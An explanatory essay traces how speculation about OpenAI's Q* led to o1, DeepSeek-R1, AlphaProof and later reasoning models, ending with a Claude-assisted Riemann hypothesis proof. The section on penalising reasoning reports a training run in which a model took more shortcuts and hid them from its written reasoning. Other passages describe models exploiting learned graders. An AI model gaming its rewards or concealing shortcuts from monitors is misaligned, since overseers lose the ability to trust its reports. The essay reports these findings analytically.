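Lee's last clue was a post by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought Q* was probably OpenAI's attempt at planning and that the company had "pretty much hired Noam Brown to work on that". Brown had also worked at Meta, but LeCun seems to have been reasoning from the same hire as Lee, so his post adds little evidence for Lee's guess.

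In a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown recalled telling Ilya Sutskever in late 2021 that a general method of reasoning would take a long time to find. Sutskever replied that it might not be that hard, and Brown learned only later that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on it. Brown also said the work had produced "very conclusive signs of life" around October or November 2023. Lee was therefore right that hiring Brown showed what OpenAI cared about, though the research began before Brown joined. The dates also make it more likely that the leak was about a real advance.

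### Two obstacles

Lee compared search to working at a whiteboard, where people sketch a solution, find that it fails, erase half of it and try something else. A language model that could do the same might consider thousands of solutions to a maths problem overnight and have a few promising ones by morning. He thought OpenAI would have to overcome at least two obstacles before it could build such a model.

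AlphaGo improved by practicing against itself, which it could do on a huge scale because the rules of Go determine who has won. To practice on that scale, a language model would need an equally automatic way to check its solutions, since people could not mark enough of them.

Lee calls this "self-play", but he uses the term loosely, also applying it to a robot hand practising on a simulated Rubik's Cube with no opponent. The distinction matters because competition works well only in certain games. Brown told Latent Space that self-play converges on a strategy no opponent can beat on average in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In a field like maths, he said, it leads to "really weird behavior". A language model needs a reliable checker for maths, and answer keys already provided one for final answers. The lack of a checker was therefore most serious for individual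 steps, and for problems such as proofs and essays, where comparing the last line with a key is not enough.

Lee considered the other obstacle "more fundamental". He argued that a general reasoner has to learn while it works on a problem. When people try a solution that fails, they understand the problem better, which helps them come up with better ideas and judge those ideas more accurately. AlphaGo's networks did not change during a game. This was fine for Go, because self-play could prepare them for the full range of positions, but a research problem by definition differs from anything in training.

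The wedding puzzle shows how a search that doesn't learn from its failures wastes effort. With the first two tables fixed, there are 11 legal third tables that include none of Henry, Louise and Margaret, and all of them fail for the same reason. A person would see the reason after one or two failures and put the three at separate tables. A search that only deletes its last step could try all 11. Lee points out that Tree of Thoughts makes this worse, because it removes information from the context window when it switches branches, and the model has no other record of what it has learned.

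He mentions one partial remedy, *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023), which lets a step draw on several earlier branches at once, as a tree does not. Its main example is sorting a long list of digits, a task in which language models get the number of repeated digits wrong. The system splits the list, then has the model sort each part and merge the results. It sorted 62% better than Tree of Thoughts by the paper's own measure, and cost at least 31% less. But a person has to plan the splitting and merging in advance, and the model itself never changes. *Framework of Thoughts* (2026) relaxes the fixed plan by letting the graph develop as the system works.

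A program could handle the wedding puzzle more simply, by keeping a note that Henry, Louise and Margaret need separate tables when it erases the third one. Lee's objection is weaker for lessons like this, which fit in a sentence. He was more concerned with new abstractions that go beyond the training data and change which steps the model proposes. He suspected that forming them would take "a more fundamental architectural innovation" than a better search. He wrote that the human brain shows this is possible, but that it might be a while before anyone managed it in a computer.

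## From Q* to o1 and later reasoning models, 2024 to 2026

By mid-2024 OpenAI had renamed Q* as Strawberry, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’*, published that July. Two sources told Reuters that they had seen demonstrations earlier that year in which Q* answered science and maths questions too hard for the commercial models of the time. An internal document listed OpenAI's goals for Strawberry, including models that could browse the web on their own and carry out long research tasks, but did not explain how Strawberry worked.

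One source compared it to STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, a method from Stanford. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning* as a loop:

1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes out reasoning and an answer for each question in a large set.
2. A program keeps the reasoning that ended in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, it receives the right answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads there. The program keeps the successful attempts.
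4. The researchers finetune the original model on everything the program kept, and use the result for the next round.

The loop needs an answer key, but nobody has to write or mark the reasoning steps. With this training, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, almost level with a finetuned GPT-3 about 30 times larger. On GSM8K, OpenAI's grade-school maths set, the model scored only 10.7%. The loop also keeps bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer, the weakness that DeepMind had measured in 2022.

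OpenAI released the first Strawberry model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The link between Strawberry and o1 is well established. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* introduces its three guests as researchers who worked on Project Strawberry. Lightman was also lead author on OpenAI's 2023 paper about checking solutions step by step, so Lee had been reading work by one of the project's researchers. The link between Q* and Strawberry depends more on the Reuters story, though Brown's later account of early results in October or November 2023 is consistent with it.

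### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason in a chain of thought. The model learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when one was not working. Its accuracy rose with more training and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or how it calculated rewards.

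The main maths test was the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the best American high-school students:

| Model and method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous leading model | 12% |
| o1, one attempt per problem | 74% |
| o1, majority vote over 64 attempts | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 attempts as ranked by a learned scoring function | 93% |

The last row is essentially OpenAI's 2021 verifier method with a far better generator, and it still scored 19 points higher than a single attempt. But the generator had improved so much that choosing among many attempts was no longer necessary on older tests. On the 500 MATH problems from the 2023 paper, o1 scored 94.8% with one attempt, while the earlier system reached 78.2% by choosing among 1,860 attempts.

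Selection also helped in programming. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many programs, then used tests and a learned scoring function to choose which to submit. It scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 when submissions were chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it passed the gold-medal threshold without any selection strategy.

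### Lee's tests and his case for reinforcement learning

Lee tried the new models within days. In Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, he reports that o1 solved his wedding-seating puzzle in 35 seconds, while GPT-4o got stuck much as GPT-4 had and broke the rules to seat the last guests. OpenAI showed users a running summary of o1's reasoning. It included the backtracking that Lee had said language models needed, with o1 reconsidering its fourth table because Louise's preferences made the fifth too difficult.

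He explained the improvement by comparing imitation with reinforcement learning. A model trained by imitation learns to reproduce its examples token by token. If the example has "2+2=4", the training penalises both "two and two make four" and "2+2=5", though only the latter is wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward any wording that leads to the right result.

Imitation also leaves a model poorly prepared to recover from its own mistakes. Lee retells a story from Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* about Stéphane Ross, a graduate student who tried to teach a network to play a racing game by copying his driving. Ross rarely left the middle of the track, so the network never saw how to get back there, and its small errors grew until it drove off the road. In a chain of 50 reasoning steps with a 2% chance of error at each, the chance of making no mistake is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

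That calculation assumes that any mistake makes the final answer wrong. If the model corrects half of its mistakes, the effective error rate falls to 1% and the chance of success rises to about 61%. Without such corrections, it would have to cut its error rate to about 0.2% per step to succeed nine times in ten. Learning to correct mistakes therefore helps a lot on long problems, and a model can learn this from its own attempts because they contain the kinds of mistakes it makes.

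Lee also found limits to o1's abilities. He had GPT-4o write a program that generated long stories about people moving marbles between jars. GPT-4o could follow about 50 steps, while the o1 models could follow up to 200 but made many mistakes at 250. They also failed at a street-map problem and recommended illegal chess moves.

### Search inside one chain of thought

Lee had been more confident about search than about reinforcement learning, but his guess about reinforcement learning held up better. OpenAI's announcement of o1 does not mention a tree of partial solutions or a separate program that decides which branch to explore. Sequoia Capital is describing the training when it calls o1 the most general merger so far of language models with AlphaGo-style deep reinforcement learning, and the backtracking it mentions happens within chains of thought. Brown also wrote after the release that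 o1 was a model and not a "system", trained to produce a very long chain of thought before its answer.

Lambert, whose guess about Q* had included Tree of Thoughts and a step-scoring model, changed his mind as well. In *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (December 2024), he argued that reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes was enough to explain what o1 did. On this view, the model searches within one continuous text. It writes out a seating plan, checks it, records that it fails and tries another.

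Lee had doubted in 2023 that this would scale, because failed attempts use up the context window. But because those attempts stay in the window, the model can use them to identify why the last one failed, which Tree of Thoughts does not allow. Context space was also less scarce by the time of o1-preview, whose window held 128,000 tokens.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, provided the best public evidence in January 2025 with its report *DeepSeek-R1*. It trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it any human-written reasoning. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and simple rules rewarded correct results and the requested format. The algorithm then gave every answer a score relative to its group:

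advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of 16 answers are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and it began to write longer chains of thought and recheck its own work without being told to. The finished model, R1, which was also trained on some written examples, scored 79.8%, about the same as o1.

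DeepSeek had also tried the two techniques that Lee and Lambert expected, and listed both as unsuccessful. Rewarding individual steps was difficult because steps were hard to define outside neat maths problems, their correctness was hard to judge automatically, and the model learned to exploit the network that judged them. DeepSeek found such a network useful for ranking finished answers, but not enough to justify the extra computation.

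The other technique was Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used to explore continuations. DeepSeek split answers into parts and used a value network to guide the search. But text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game, so the researchers had to limit how far each branch could spread. As a result, the search tended to settle on mediocre solutions. A good value network might have prevented this, but they found one very difficult to train. Search could improve a finished model's answers, but the researchers could not get the model to keep improving by learning from its own searches, as AlphaGo's successors had.

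OpenAI had more computing power and 800,000 human step labels, so it may have succeeded where DeepSeek failed. It could also have used tree search to produce training data without using it in the released model. But R1 shows that neither technique was necessary to reach o1's level in maths.

### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof is much closer to the system Lee described. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes how it works. One network suggests the next proof steps and estimates how promising the resulting position is, and a tree search uses both to decide which steps to explore. Lean determines whether a proof is valid, just as the rules of Go determined whether AlphaGo had won.

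Unlike a Go program, which can practise by playing against itself, a proof system needs theorems to prove. The researchers trained a language model to translate maths problems from ordinary language into Lean, and it turned about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements. Many of these statements were inaccurate translations, but AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove them.

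At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and DeepMind's geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points, one short of gold. People had to translate the problems into the formal language Lean, and some solutions took days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, experimental language models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard within the contest's time limits, writing their proofs in ordinary language. AlphaProof's AlphaGo-style design no longer led in this contest, though DeepMind's new model still searched widely by exploring several lines of thought in parallel.

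### Grading without an answer key

Lee had named the lack of an automatic checker as one of OpenAI's two obstacles. For o1, the company worked mostly on maths and programming, where this was the smallest obstacle because the problems have right answers. Lee pointed out in Understanding AI that software can often generate new problems of this kind along with their solutions. He found o1 no better than other leading models at reasoning about language, and suspected that OpenAI had no automatic way to produce training data for it. OpenAI's own comparison partly supports him. Human judges strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for maths, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

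Developers have since turned to language models as judges. Lee covered an early form of this in his June 2025 explainer *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*. Anthropic wrote a list of principles in plain English and had a model judge which responses followed them, replacing many of the human ratings. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge a checklist for each question. For a medical question, the list might include naming the likely diagnosis and warning about a dangerous drug combination. This worked better than asking the judge for a single overall score.

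Proofs are harder to check automatically, because there may be no final number to compare with an answer key. DeepSeek returned to the problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), ten months after giving up on step rewards. It trained one model to grade proofs, using examples graded by experts, and a second to check whether the faults the first reported were real. It trained a third to write proofs that the grading model would accept and to assess its own work accurately. Using a lot of computing power on each problem, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very difficult mathematics exam for undergraduates.

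So the lack of a checker was a real but not permanent obstacle. A learned judge is still much easier to exploit than a rule, because training rewards the model for any answer the judge scores highly, even if it scores highly for the wrong reasons.

### Penalising what a model writes

This kind of training can also go wrong in another way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

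If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions reflect how many the model took, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number hidden rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause of the increase in hidden shortcuts, though this was only one small run.

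Process supervision, the method in OpenAI's 2023 paper, penalises incorrect steps, so the model can improve its grade by getting the maths right. Google's penalty was for revealing a shortcut, which the model could avoid by leaving the shortcut out of its text. But a step grader also sees only the text, so a model may learn to write steps that merely look correct. OpenAI had already said in 2024 that it could not train o1's chain of thought to follow company policy or please users if it wanted to monitor that text for signs of manipulation. It hid the raw text from users, partly for this reason and partly for competitive advantage.

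### Learning while working on a problem

The "more fundamental" obstacle Lee described was the need for a model to learn from a problem while working on it. AlphaProof did this within eight months of his article. For the hardest Olympiad problems, it generated huge numbers of variants, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and trained on them until it could solve the original. Its network therefore changed during the contest, unlike AlphaGo's, which stayed fixed during a game. Lee had suspected that forming new abstractions would require a new architecture, but DeepMind used the same kind of network as before and continued the same training loop during the contest.

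*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to an open language model. The researchers use reinforcement learning to train the model on a single problem, such as making a piece of code run faster, and reward the best solution it finds instead of its average performance. They improved on earlier results in mathematics, programming and biology for a few hundred dollars per problem.

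Both methods depend on a score. AlphaProof can learn from a variant because Lean confirms the proof, and the language model can learn because a program measures its code. Lee's two obstacles are therefore closely related. A system can now learn as it works, but only when a checker gives it something reliable to learn from.

The learning is also narrow, because the adjusted network is built for one problem, whereas a human mathematician carries the lesson to the next. Research on continual learning aims to let a model keep absorbing new knowledge in this way without losing what it knew. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, proposed networks whose parts update at different speeds, so that some keep changing during use while others stay stable. The published tests used small models.

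People constantly forget the details of a book or conversation but remember its main ideas, and Lee thought in 2024 that models lacked this ability. The 250-step marble story fitted easily into o1-preview's context window, but the model still failed on it, so he concluded in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that larger windows would not be enough. In November 2025, the newsletter published another article on the subject, *Context rot*, about how models tend to perform worse as their windows fill up.

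### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 2023, Brown had used the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed, as an example to argue for slower and more expensive reasoning. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from an announcement by Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who proved it with Claude, describing the work. The announcement's timeline runs from 6 October 2026, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

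Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, by Alpöge's account, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Their template was an argument by Stepanov that proves a version of the hypothesis for objects similar to polynomials. It relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Differentiating reveals the multiplicity of a function, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent.

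Using ideas from the simplified setting, Alpöge and Claude examined chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each lift imitating multiplicity. Claude suggested the chain's length, √X links for a weighted count of primes up to X, so a count up to a million would need a thousand links. Alpöge thought this suggestion would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that there were tens of comparable moments.

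The announcement makes it difficult to argue that a language model can only recombine familiar steps. It is weaker evidence that Claude can learn by itself over a long project, because an expert chose the direction. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's observation that Alpöge guided Claude repeatedly for months, whereas most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Alpöge may have supplied some of the memory and judgement that Lee thought a model would need.

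Lean made the proof much easier to check. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists four tests. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that the code proved that exact statement, and several independent programs accepted the proof. Only the first test needed human mathematical judgement, and experts had supplied it before the proof existed.

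Understanding the proof takes longer. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the 17 million lines of Lean in about 76,000, and that the shorter version also passed its checks. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, is writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Its second draft is 265 pages long and still derives the central inequality from thirteen assumptions that it does not prove.
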